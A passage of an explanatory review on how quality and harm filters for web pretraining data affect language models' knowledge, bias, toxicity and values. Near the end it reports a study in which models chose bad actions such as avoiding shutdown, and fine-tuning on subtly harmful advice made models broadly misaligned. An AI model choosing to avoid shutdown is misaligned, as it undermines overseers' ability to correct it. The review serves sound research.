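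OLMo-2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the others. But one of the Gaperon models, trained on different data, had the same gap, and Llama-2 had a gap of 3.9 points. The matched questions may be easier, or copies of them may be common across the web. The figures are good evidence that the filtered data contains benchmark text, but weaker evidence that this text raised the scores.

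A benchmark's source material can favour some training sets. HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, takes its questions from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and from video captions. The small OLMo-2 model beat the small Gaperon model by 18.6 points on the WikiHow questions but by only 10.9 on the captions. A filter that keeps more how-to guides could therefore raise the overall score more than it improves common sense.

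Gaperon's own scorer gives benchmark questions little advantage. Models trained on the text it chose did poorly on benchmarks, though the developers think the approach improved the models' writing. They list other possible causes of the low scores, including numerical precision and the timing of changes to the training mix.

Filters can rank differently from one experiment to another, even on the same benchmark. In CuraWeb's experiment, which trained 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 28.0% on MMLU and the DCLM model scored 39.2%. In Wettig and colleagues' experiment, FineWeb-Edu's scorer was slightly ahead of DCLM's. The models differed in size and training, and the two teams used different evaluation software. For small models, question format may affect scores as much as knowledge does.

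### Rare facts

No published experiment appears to have tested whether quality filtering makes models forget rare facts. *CuraWeb* argues that strict filters marginalise such knowledge and that its own corpus covers more of it. Its model averaged 48.1% on ten standard benchmarks, against 46.3% for the next best, but none of those benchmarks specifically tests rare facts.

Earlier research summarised in *LLM-Metrics* (2026) gives an indirect reason to expect some effect, because it found that a model's recall of a fact depends strongly on how often the fact appears in the training data. At a fixed budget, however, random sampling also loses rare facts. The table gives the chance of losing all ten pages that contain a given fact in Wettig and colleagues' pool, assuming each page survives independently at the average rate for its topic.

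| Topic of the fact | Random sample | FineWeb-Edu's scorer | DCLM's scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Entertainment | 20% | 74% | 17% |

In this simple case, filtering moves the losses from one subject to another. Filtering with FineWeb-Edu's scorer would keep nearly all such facts about history and lose most of those about entertainment. Real pages aren't kept or dropped independently, because pages about the same obscure subject tend to share a style and a source. If all ten were posts on one fan forum, the filter could easily drop them all.

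Removing even a few pages could affect which facts a model learns. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with 1 billion parameters every 20,000 training steps on PopQA, a set of questions about particular people, places and works. The researchers also counted how often each question's subject and answer had appeared together in the training text since the previous test. The model learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared only one to ten times. Average measures can miss changes in how well a model learns rare facts, as *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) found when low-precision arithmetic slowed this learning. *LMEnt* didn't compare filters, but researchers could apply its method to two models that differ only in how their training pages were selected.

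## Does filtering still help when compute is plentiful?

In Wettig and colleagues' experiment, the scorers left enough text that no model had to repeat a page, but a developer with a larger budget can run out of filtered text. A training run of 23.8 trillion tokens, the length of Beam's, would go through DCLM's filtered dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens about six times, or through FineWeb-Edu about 18 times.

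A strict filter gives a model better text per training step, but it leaves fewer pages to train on, and the model learns less from a page each time it repeats. A looser filter adds pages that are worse on average but new. Even a loosely filtered dataset contains many near-copies, so it has much less new text than its total size. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl and had 3.7 trillion left after removing near-duplicates across all snapshots.

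### Thresholds that depend on compute

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers can't choose a good filtering threshold without knowing how long they will train. The researchers trained some CLIP models on a full DataComp pool of 128 million image–caption pairs, and others on only the roughly 10% of pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.28. After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, the models trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average across 18 tests. After about 450 million, the models trained on the full pool overtook them. By then, the filtered-data models had trained on each of their pairs about 35 times, and the full-pool models had trained on each of theirs three or four times.

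The best threshold shifted in the same way. With 32 million training samples, keeping the top 10–20% of pairs by CLIP score worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst. With 640 million, the order reversed.

Goyal and colleagues describe the error after *n* samples as *y* = *anᵇ* + *d*, where *d* is the error that remains however long training lasts. The exponent *b* is negative, and the further it is below zero, the faster the error falls. Repetition weakens it. After *k* earlier uses of a sample, the exponent is

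*b* × (½)^(*k*/τ)

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. Suppose that good pairs start with an exponent three times as large as ordinary pairs, and that τ is 5. On its ninth use, a good pair's exponent is 3 × (½)^(8/5), or 0.99 times that of a new ordinary pair. From then on, the new pair is worth more.

The reversal may come at a different point for text. CLIP learns by comparing each image with the captions of other images, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size. Goyal and colleagues note that the reversal could come much later with a pool ten times as large.

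### Repeating the filtered text

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that strict filtering can still help when the filtered text is repeated many times. They compared ten passes over DCLM's filtered text with one pass over a set about ten times as large that had only gone through RefinedWeb's rules, so both runs used the same number of tokens. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens.

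Repeating training data does harm because the network starts to memorise individual pages. Fang and colleagues countered this with stronger weight decay, which pulls the network's parameters towards zero during training. The table shows scores for the 12.6-billion-parameter models trained on DCLM's text. Each score is a normalised average over 22 tests, in per cent.

| Passes over the same text | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
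|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost by training for ten passes. With this change, ten passes over the strictly filtered text beat one pass over the larger set at several compute budgets.

Fang and colleagues didn't expect this to hold at every budget. They thought that if data were much scarcer than compute, many passes over the strict set would probably do worse than a couple of passes over the looser one. Their main comparison gave the looser set only one pass, so it doesn't cover a developer who has enough compute to repeat the looser set too.

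They also tried repeating documents unequally. When text was limited, giving the best documents up to five copies and the others fewer scored 41.2%, compared with 40.4% for keeping only the best and repeating them equally. The difference is small, but unequal repetition keeps more lower-scoring pages.

### Training on the whole pool

Mohri and colleagues tested the case that Fang and colleagues had left open. They compared datasets by the lowest loss that each could produce at any cost:

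*L*\*(*D*) = the minimum, over model size *M* and training length *N*, of the loss after training on *D*

The researchers made five filtered versions of their sample of 670 million Common Crawl tokens. Three used a single rule each, to select English pages, remove repetitive ones, or require common English words. The fourth used the full set of RefinedWeb rules, and the fifth used the complete DCLM pipeline, which left only about 14 million tokens. The researchers trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each dataset, varying the training length and tuning the weight decay. Some runs reached 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the unfiltered sample.

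The smallest model never did as well on the unfiltered pool as on the first four filtered versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the pool than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point earlier. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pool had the lowest loss, 3.37, and the trend suggested that a still larger model would do better. Results on PIQA, ARC-Easy and SIQA were noisier but roughly agreed.

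The comparison with DCLM could be unfair, because a 10-billion-token run would repeat the 14 million tokens left by the filter about 700 times. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM text, about seven times as much. The pool still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

It is more surprising that models had lower loss when trained without the English filter, because that filter removed almost 72% of the tokens and the three collections used to measure loss are in English. The non-English text it removed therefore either helped the models predict English or did too little harm to cancel the benefit of the English pages removed by mistake.

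### How much junk can a model absorb?

Mohri and colleagues next added two kinds of deliberately bad text to the pool. The first was random strings, which they made by inventing 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and joining them in random order. The second was extra Common Crawl pages with the words of each page shuffled. The shuffled text was up to eight times the size of the pool.

Random strings and shuffled pages both harmed the 15-million-parameter model. As models grew, the harm from random strings shrank towards zero, and shuffled pages became useful. At 330 million parameters, every dose of shuffled text except the largest gave a lower loss than the pool alone after about 11 billion training tokens. The largest dose hadn't done so by 100 billion tokens, though the loss was still falling.

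Shuffling destroys grammar but keeps a page's vocabulary together, so a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together. The benefit disappeared for the first word of a document, where the model has no earlier text to show whether the page is shuffled.

A simplified linear model in the paper suggests why size matters. It has to learn several tasks, each with its own kind of input, but can store only *r* independent patterns. If the data contains ρ patterns, with strengths σ₁ to σ_ρ from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is

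σ²₍ᵣ₊₁₎ + … + σ²_ρ + noise

Junk doesn't harm a model large enough to learn all the patterns in its training data, but a smaller model loses the weakest patterns first. A pattern's strength depends partly on how often it occurs, so in a small model, common junk could displace rare useful text. Removing the filter therefore won't necessarily help rare material unless the model is large enough. The formula assumes that the inputs of different tasks don't overlap, which isn't true of a dialect that shares most of its words with standard English.

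False statements are more dangerous than gibberish because nothing marks them as different from true ones. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough pages say it is Copenhagen. To see how common such errors are, they took Common Crawl pages that matched keywords from MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the right answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The other three subjects had at least 12 supporting pages for each contradicting one. Most of the pages neither supported nor contradicted the answer, and this was a brief check on subjects with distinctive keywords.

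A second model in the paper treats a network's answer as a weighted vote among similar training documents. In this model, filtering helps only if it keeps a larger share of the documents with the right answer than of those with a wrong one. Suppose 90 of 100 relevant pages have the right answer. A filter that keeps 10% of those pages and 5% of the wrong ones raises the share of right answers from 90% to 95%. If the filter keeps only 2% of the right pages because most of them are forum posts, and still keeps 5% of the wrong ones, the share falls to 78%. A filter can therefore make a model less accurate on a subject even if it improves the data overall.

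### From a sample to the whole crawl

The full DCLM pool has 240 trillion tokens, about 360,000 times as many as the first sample. To estimate the result at that size, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger samples, using only the RefinedWeb rules as the filter. The table shows when unfiltered text became better than filtered text for training a model with 1 billion parameters.

| Tokens in the pool | Passes needed | Total training tokens |
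|---|---|---|
| 670 million | About 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | About 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | About 10 | 100 billion |

As the pool grew 15-fold, the training needed for it to overtake the filtered text grew about 150-fold. In the largest sample, the pool never overtook the filtered text for a model with 80 million parameters. Larger models needed fewer passes over the data, so whether the pool overtakes the filtered text depends on model size, training length and pool size.

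The team extrapolated twice, assuming 600 training tokens per parameter in one case and four passes over the data in the other. In both cases, they predicted that training on the full pool would overtake training on its filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, counting six operations per parameter per token.

The agreement gives the estimate only limited support, because the two methods imply very different models. At 10³⁰ operations, a model trained on 600 tokens per parameter would have about 17 trillion parameters and make 42 passes over the pool, while a model trained for four passes would have about 170 trillion parameters. The largest sample was also 24,000 times smaller than the full pool, and some of the crossing points used for the estimate were extrapolated from shorter runs.

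Duplicates add to the uncertainty. A small random sample contains few of them, but Fang and colleagues found that near-copies rose from 33% to 83% of DCLM's filtered text when 20 times as many crawl files were used. The full pool therefore has a much smaller share of unique text than the samples do. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge the difference but don't expect it to change their general conclusion.

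No known training run has used close to 10³⁰ operations. One of the largest reported figures is nearly 10²⁷, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about a thousandth of the estimate. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites the New York Times for that figure. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

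Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take a little over four years. Growth could slow after 2027, however, because about a third of it has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI doubts that runs can keep getting longer.

The estimate also doesn't cover learned quality filters, because the filtered version had gone through only RefinedWeb's rules. In the smallest sample, the unfiltered pool beat DCLM's text too, but the team didn't estimate when that would happen for the whole crawl.

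### Later experiments on repetition

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with DCLM's data. One pass over the unfiltered pool gave a lower loss than 32 passes over the strictly filtered text. With equal numbers of passes, however, more strictly filtered text always gave better results. The researchers therefore think a filter of intermediate strictness would probably beat both extremes. Their models were small, with 80 million active parameters.

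The study focused on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and have become the dominant design for large models. These models were more sensitive to repetition than ordinary ones. Ordinary models with 80 million parameters could train on the same text about eight times with little harm, while mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters began to degrade at four. After 32 passes they did worse than ordinary models, although they had started ahead. Developers of such models may therefore have reason to loosen their filters sooner. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training reduced the damage, but no method fully matched training on new text.

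Wang and Kanamori (2026) found in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* that the best number of repetitions for a small model may not be best for a larger one. On a mathematical and scientific collection, a model with 520 million parameters did better with eight repetitions than with 16.

Other results favour moderate filtering over none. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, a May 2026 paper, reports that loosening the threshold beat repeating the top-scoring slice when that slice was very small. With five or ten times as much text, the choice mattered much less. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that strong weight decay cut overfitting by about 70%, which would let developers repeat filtered text more times. They advise spending extra compute beyond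 a certain point on a larger model rather than on more passes.

Developers have also made different choices. Reflection applied thresholds to English and science pages for Beam but used no learned filter on mathematics. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes every filtering decision as a trade-off between quality and token count. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares training an image generator with and without an extra set of filtering rules over 1.6 million steps. The developers left the rules out to keep broad coverage, although their "unfiltered" data had already been deduplicated and recaptioned.

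### Which discarded text is useful?

Mohri and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that text that filters discard is useful on average to a large enough model. They are much weaker evidence about rare or minority writing. The team averaged loss over three collections: the English part of C4 and FineWeb-Edu, both already filtered, and Cosmopedia, which language models wrote. Raw web text improved the prediction of this much cleaner text, which makes the result more impressive. But a model that improved on all three collections could improve far more, or not at all, on African American Language, poetry or beekeepers' arguments. The published results don't separate dialects, groups of writers or subjects.

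Shuffled pages also helped, so some of the benefit could come from extra vocabulary, or from the model repeating each page less often, rather than from good pages that filters wrongly rejected. *Unlocking Latent Value* picked out useful kinds of page from lower-scoring bands, but at a fixed budget. No published experiment appears to have returned one group's rejected pages to the training data and measured the effect when compute is plentiful.

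If the main result holds for the whole crawl, developers with enough compute can train a good model without discarding rare text. At current compute budgets, filtering still improves models by developers' usual measures, so they are more likely to lower their thresholds gradually than to drop them. As a threshold falls, the highest-scoring of the removed pages return first, so the lowest-scoring groups recover last. In the earlier hypothetical example, where the two groups' mean scores were half a standard deviation apart, majority pages were still 1.6 times as likely as minority pages to survive when the filter kept half of the majority pages.

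## Does filtering change a model's values?

Quality filters could change a model's values as well as its knowledge. "Values" here means tendencies that researchers can measure, such as preferring stereotyped sentences, producing abuse, taking sides on policy, or choosing the unethical option in a scenario. For a filter to change these, it must first change which people and opinions appear in the training text. That change must then alter the base model (the model at the end of pretraining), and the difference must survive post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. There is good evidence that filters change whom the data mentions, but weaker evidence for the later steps.

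### The C4 word list

Some of the best-documented losses come from a hand-written rule, which is a useful comparison for learned filters. C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms, whatever the context. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied the list to web sentences that name people. The five most frequent matches were "dick" (also a man's nickname), "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude".

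*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined the list's effects in 2021 and found that such lists suppress non-pornographic text from queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with harmless mentions of body parts and identities. Dodge, Sap and colleagues also found that the list removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language (AAL).

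In counts by Deas and colleagues, the word list reduced C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8%. It removed 37% of the documents that their detector labelled as AAL, reducing them from 447,032 to 280,604. The 37% figure is uncertain because the detector raised many false alarms, and some of these, such as hip-hop keyword lists, may contain more banned words than ordinary AAL does. Sentences that leave out "is" were the most common AAL feature before filtering but were far less common in the AAL that remained.

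The list did remove some text that AAL speakers object to. Deas and colleagues had AAL speakers read samples from both versions of C4, and they judged a smaller share of the filtered texts than of the unfiltered ones to be stereotyping or inappropriate for a language model to produce. They still considered 28.9% of the AAL texts in the filtered version inappropriate, and many of these got past the list with altered spellings or asterisks. The annotators agreed little on either judgement, so these shares are rough. Still, restoring everything the list removed would bring back abuse and caricature along with ordinary speech.

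### Harm filters and quality filters

Harm filters are meant to remove abusive, hateful or sexual text. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared five of them with two learned quality filters built like GPT-3's, one using Wikipedia as its reference corpus and the other an open copy of WebText. They found about 128,000 mentions of named people in each of five Common Crawl samples and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The table shows the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed. The "post-colonial" groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

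| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
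| Quality filter, WebText copy | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Most of the harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, while both quality filters removed mentions of men at a higher rate. The quality filters also changed the overall balance much more. Women made up 21.5% of mentions before filtering. Based on the removal rates, their share would be 21.2% after C4's word list and 24.7% after the quality filter based on WebText.

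Part of the harm filters' effect comes from removing pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't one of Western women's five most common occupations in the full data. The study counts only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, and it counts people mentioned on a page rather than its writers. More mentions of women therefore don't necessarily mean more writing by women or a kinder view of them.

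A quality filter is a poor substitute for a harm filter. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but at least 90% of those that a harm filter had flagged. The WebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the surviving text than of the original. Similarly, Longpre and colleagues found that the most toxic documents in C4 had higher predicted quality than the least toxic ones.

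Some developers have assumed otherwise. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, describes a toxicity filter that the developers didn't apply to FineWeb-Edu or a similar educational dataset because they considered the educational scorer's selection already filtered. They may be right. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't test educational scorers, but their results are a reason to check.

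Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues looked at mentions of gender and origin more broadly, again in Common Crawl. They took sentences that at least one of four harm filters had flagged and measured the share that each filter had flagged. C4's word list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It had flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. The calculation left out sentences that no filter had flagged, so these figures don't show how much of all text about each group the list would remove. Hatebase, another of the four filters, flagged a smaller share of the transgender mentions (3.5%) than of the cisgender ones (5.7%), because its slurs don't include words aimed at transgender people.

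Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged. One such sentence, flagged by Dolma's classifier, describes how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. The students most often kept a sentence for its practical information, and next most often for its political viewpoint. The team had chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters' error rate on typical text is probably lower. The filters also missed text that one or both students would have removed, including an advertisement for sexual webcam performances that passed all four.

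### Do filters tilt the data politically?

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political balance of six open datasets. Two large language models labelled randomly sampled texts from each dataset as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where neutral included text with no political content. The team left out the code and mathematics parts of each dataset.

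| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of Olmo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
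| Dolci DPO | Training Olmo 3 on preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents were more common in every dataset, but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was highest in post-training data, which consists of prompts and answers rather than filtered web pages. In pretraining data, the ratio ranged from 1.66 to 2.55. The true ratios may be higher, because in a test on news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

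These results don't show that filters caused the skew, because Ceron and colleagues didn't compare the same pool before and after filtering. The web may lean left by this measure, or the developers may have chosen sources that do. The differences between datasets don't suggest that stricter filtering pushes text to the left. Dolmino 3 is more heavily filtered than Dolma 3 and has a slightly lower ratio, while the two least curated datasets, RefinedWeb and the Pile, have the highest ratios among the pretraining datasets. But these datasets also differ in their sources, so the comparison can't show that filtering pushes text to the right either.

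Ceron and colleagues suggest that curation has only a limited effect on political direction. They labelled documents as supporting or opposing eight kinds of policy, such as environmental protection and restrictions on migration. The four pretraining datasets had very similar patterns of support, with an average correlation of 0.96. But RefinedWeb and the Pile differed significantly from the two Olmo datasets in the strength of their leanings on foreign policy and free-market economics. Similar totals could also hide changes within one side, such as a filter replacing left-leaning union newsletters with an equal number of left-leaning university essays.

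### From filtered text to base models

The same study compared the stances in the datasets with those of models trained on them. Ceron and colleagues gave each model 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They varied the wording and sampled 2,160 answers per statement. Across the eight policy areas, the models' stances correlated with those in their own training data at 0.88 on average. The exception was Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer. Its correlation with the Pile was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

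We would expect such a correlation if models absorb opinions from their data, but it doesn't show that they do. Each figure is based on only eight policy areas. Because the datasets had nearly the same stances, a model would match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. To find out whether a filter changes a model's values, researchers need to train models that differ only in the filter used on their data.

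The closest published experiment measures stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models with 1 billion parameters from DataDecide, a collection of models trained in the same way on different data. Some differ only in how strictly a quality scorer filtered the text. The tests came from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two sets of paired sentences. One sentence in a pair might describe Italy as full of lazy people and the other as full of diligent people. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

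The researchers studied the effect of keeping only the top 10% of two datasets, as ranked by a copy of DCLM's scorer. The first dataset, Falcon+CC, combines RefinedWeb with other Common Crawl pages. The second, DCLM-Baseline, had already been through DCLM's filter.

| Dataset filtered | Change in CrowS-Pairs score | Change in StereoSet score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC | +3.70 points | +2.00 points |
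| DCLM-Baseline | −1.85 points | +1.00 point |

The filter therefore raised one measure of stereotyping on one dataset and lowered it on the other. Much of both changes could be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. These models' CrowS-Pairs scores spanned 3.94 points, more than either change in the table.

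FineWeb-Edu's scorer had a larger effect. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 59.2% on CrowS-Pairs, and the model trained on the 3% of that dataset the scorer ranked highest scored 52.0%. This seven-point drop is harder to attribute to the random seed, though it comes from one pair of models. Educational text might contain fewer stereotypes. The filtered data might also contain so little everyday writing about people that the model learned no strong associations in either direction, which would also produce a score near 50%.

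Stereotypes are only one part of what people mean by values, which also include political opinions and moral judgements. No published experiment appears to have tested whether changing only the quality filter changes a model's political opinions or moral judgements.

Harm filters have a clearer effect on base models. Longpre and colleagues' toxicity filter made models less likely to produce toxic text, as Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues note, but it also lowered question-answering scores. The drop in toxic text is the strongest argument for filtering out abuse, especially for developers whose base models other people will use without further training.

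### What survives post-training

Most people use models that have been through post-training, which might erase a filter's effects but seems to change stereotyping little. Yahia and colleagues found that Olmo 2's preference for stereotyped sentences formed within roughly the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed fairly stable through all later stages. They also compared three models before and after post-training. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in Olmo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen 2.5, and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly in all three.

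The researchers tested whether post-training had changed how the models represent stereotypes internally. They blurred the word for the group in each sentence, which weakened the model's preference between sentences, then restored the preference by copying in internal signals from a run without the blurring. In both the base and post-trained models, signals from the other model worked about as well as the model's own. Post-training apparently left the underlying associations in place. However, these tests measure which sentence a model rates as more probable, and a chatbot may refuse to write a sentence it still rates as probable.

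Ceron and colleagues found that political stances also kept their direction through post-training. Olmo 3's base model leaned the same way as the finished chatbot on all eight policy areas, but less strongly. Post-training may have strengthened the lean, since its data was more one-sided than the pretraining data. Olmo 3 was the only model for which the team had data from every training stage.

The stability of stereotypes and stances suggests that any effect of filtering could last through post-training, but neither study tested this directly by giving differently filtered versions of one model the same post-training. Two experiments ran similar tests, one adding toxic text to the training data and the other removing text about AI.

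### Toxic text and later detoxification

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on more toxic text makes it easier to correct afterwards. They trained 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25%. Because the amount of C4 was fixed, the toxic text didn't displace clean text.

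The researchers then tried four ways of making the models less toxic: a prompt asking for respectful answers; supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers; and steering, which shifts the model's internal signals away from toxicity while it writes. Perspective API rated the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. The table gives average scores on ToxiGen, whose prompts concern minority groups, and then on RealToxicityPrompts, whose unfinished sentences tend to draw out abuse.

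| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.6 / 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the C4-only model. After every treatment it was less toxic, by a small margin with supervised fine-tuning and a large one with DPO and steering. The steered models became more toxic again once the 4chan share went above 10%.

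Li and colleagues attribute this to how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap. In a toy network they built, a rare pattern overlapped more with the others, but less so as it became more common in the data. If toxicity is rare in the training text, it may overlap with unrelated concepts in the same way, and suppressing it would damage them too. Consistent with this, simple classifiers identified toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal signals of the 4chan-trained model than from those of the C4-only model.

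Steering still made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Strong steering raised the 4chan-trained model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23 and the C4-only model's from 2.60 to 2.88. Weak steering raised the 4chan-trained model's loss only to 2.65 and left it less toxic on ToxiGen than the strongly steered C4-only model. But on RealToxicityPrompts, the strongly steered C4-only model was less toxic.

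The experiment shows that a base model's toxicity is a poor guide to the finished model's, so a filter that looks beneficial before post-training can look harmful afterwards. It doesn't show that developers should drop their harm filters. Abuse is far more concentrated on 4chan than in the text a typical filter removes, and the models were small and trained on less than 26 billion tokens.

### Removing text about AI

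Web pages about AI cover news, research and films in which machines turn on people. A model that writes as an AI assistant might imitate the AI systems it has read about. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by removing text about AI from DCLM's data and training models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest.

The filter used keywords, not a learned scorer. It removed any page containing terms such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "RLHF" (a post-training method), and any page that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "manipulates" or "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a news report on a public discussion of military AI ethics. The team replaced flagged pages with repeats of other pages, so the amount of text stayed the same.

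Some models also trained on synthetic documents, written by other language models, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. These made up about 1% of the training text. Another model trained on the same amount of text about AI systems behaving badly. Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model chose the bad action. The prompt described each post-trained model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

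| Training text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 33.5 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 27.7 |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Text about AI removed, with good examples added | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples added | 50.8 | 20.9 |

On its own, the filter reduced bad choices in the base model by 14 points. When the training text also included good examples, filtering reduced bad choices by only five points, and by two after post-training. Without the prompt about being helpful and harmless, the post-trained model with filtered text and good examples made slightly more bad choices than its unfiltered counterpart (15.6% against 13.2%). Tice and colleagues conclude that the small benefit doesn't justify the trouble of filtering and the risk of losing useful text.

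These results are the best evidence that pretraining text can influence a model's choices, even after post-training. However, the synthetic documents described the same scenarios as the questions in the table, with thousands of documents for each question. On a separate set of questions with no matching documents, good examples still reduced the base model's bad choices from 40% to 6%. The scenarios were multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what a model does when it can act. The team also trained only one model of each kind.

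Bad examples had less predictable effects. The model trained on them throughout pretraining made fewer bad choices after post-training than the unfiltered model did, much as Li and colleagues' 4chan-trained models became easier to detoxify. When the team added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted through post-training, and the models chose the bad action about 42% of the time. The effect of filtering may therefore depend on when the model would have been trained on the removed data.

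A learned quality filter could also change the text about AI that a model trains on. Since FineWeb-Edu's scorer rates science higher than entertainment, it probably keeps more technical writing about AI and fewer plot summaries of robot films. Tice and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a shift could affect a model's behaviour, but all their models trained on text that DCLM's scorer had already selected, so the experiment can't show the scorer's effect.

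Later training can also overwhelm these differences. The gaps persisted when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models further on harmless programming and multiple-choice tasks. But they also fine-tuned models on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects. All the models they tested became broadly misaligned, and neither filtering nor good examples in pretraining gave consistent protection.

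## How can the losses be measured and reduced?

A developer building a dataset has everything needed to check the filter, including the pool, the scores and the discarded pages. Lucy and colleagues showed how to compare groups by running ten filters on websites with an "about" page. In a fuller audit, people would also read discarded pages and developers would train models on some of them. No team appears to have done all of this for one filter, but most of the steps have precedents.

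### An audit in six steps

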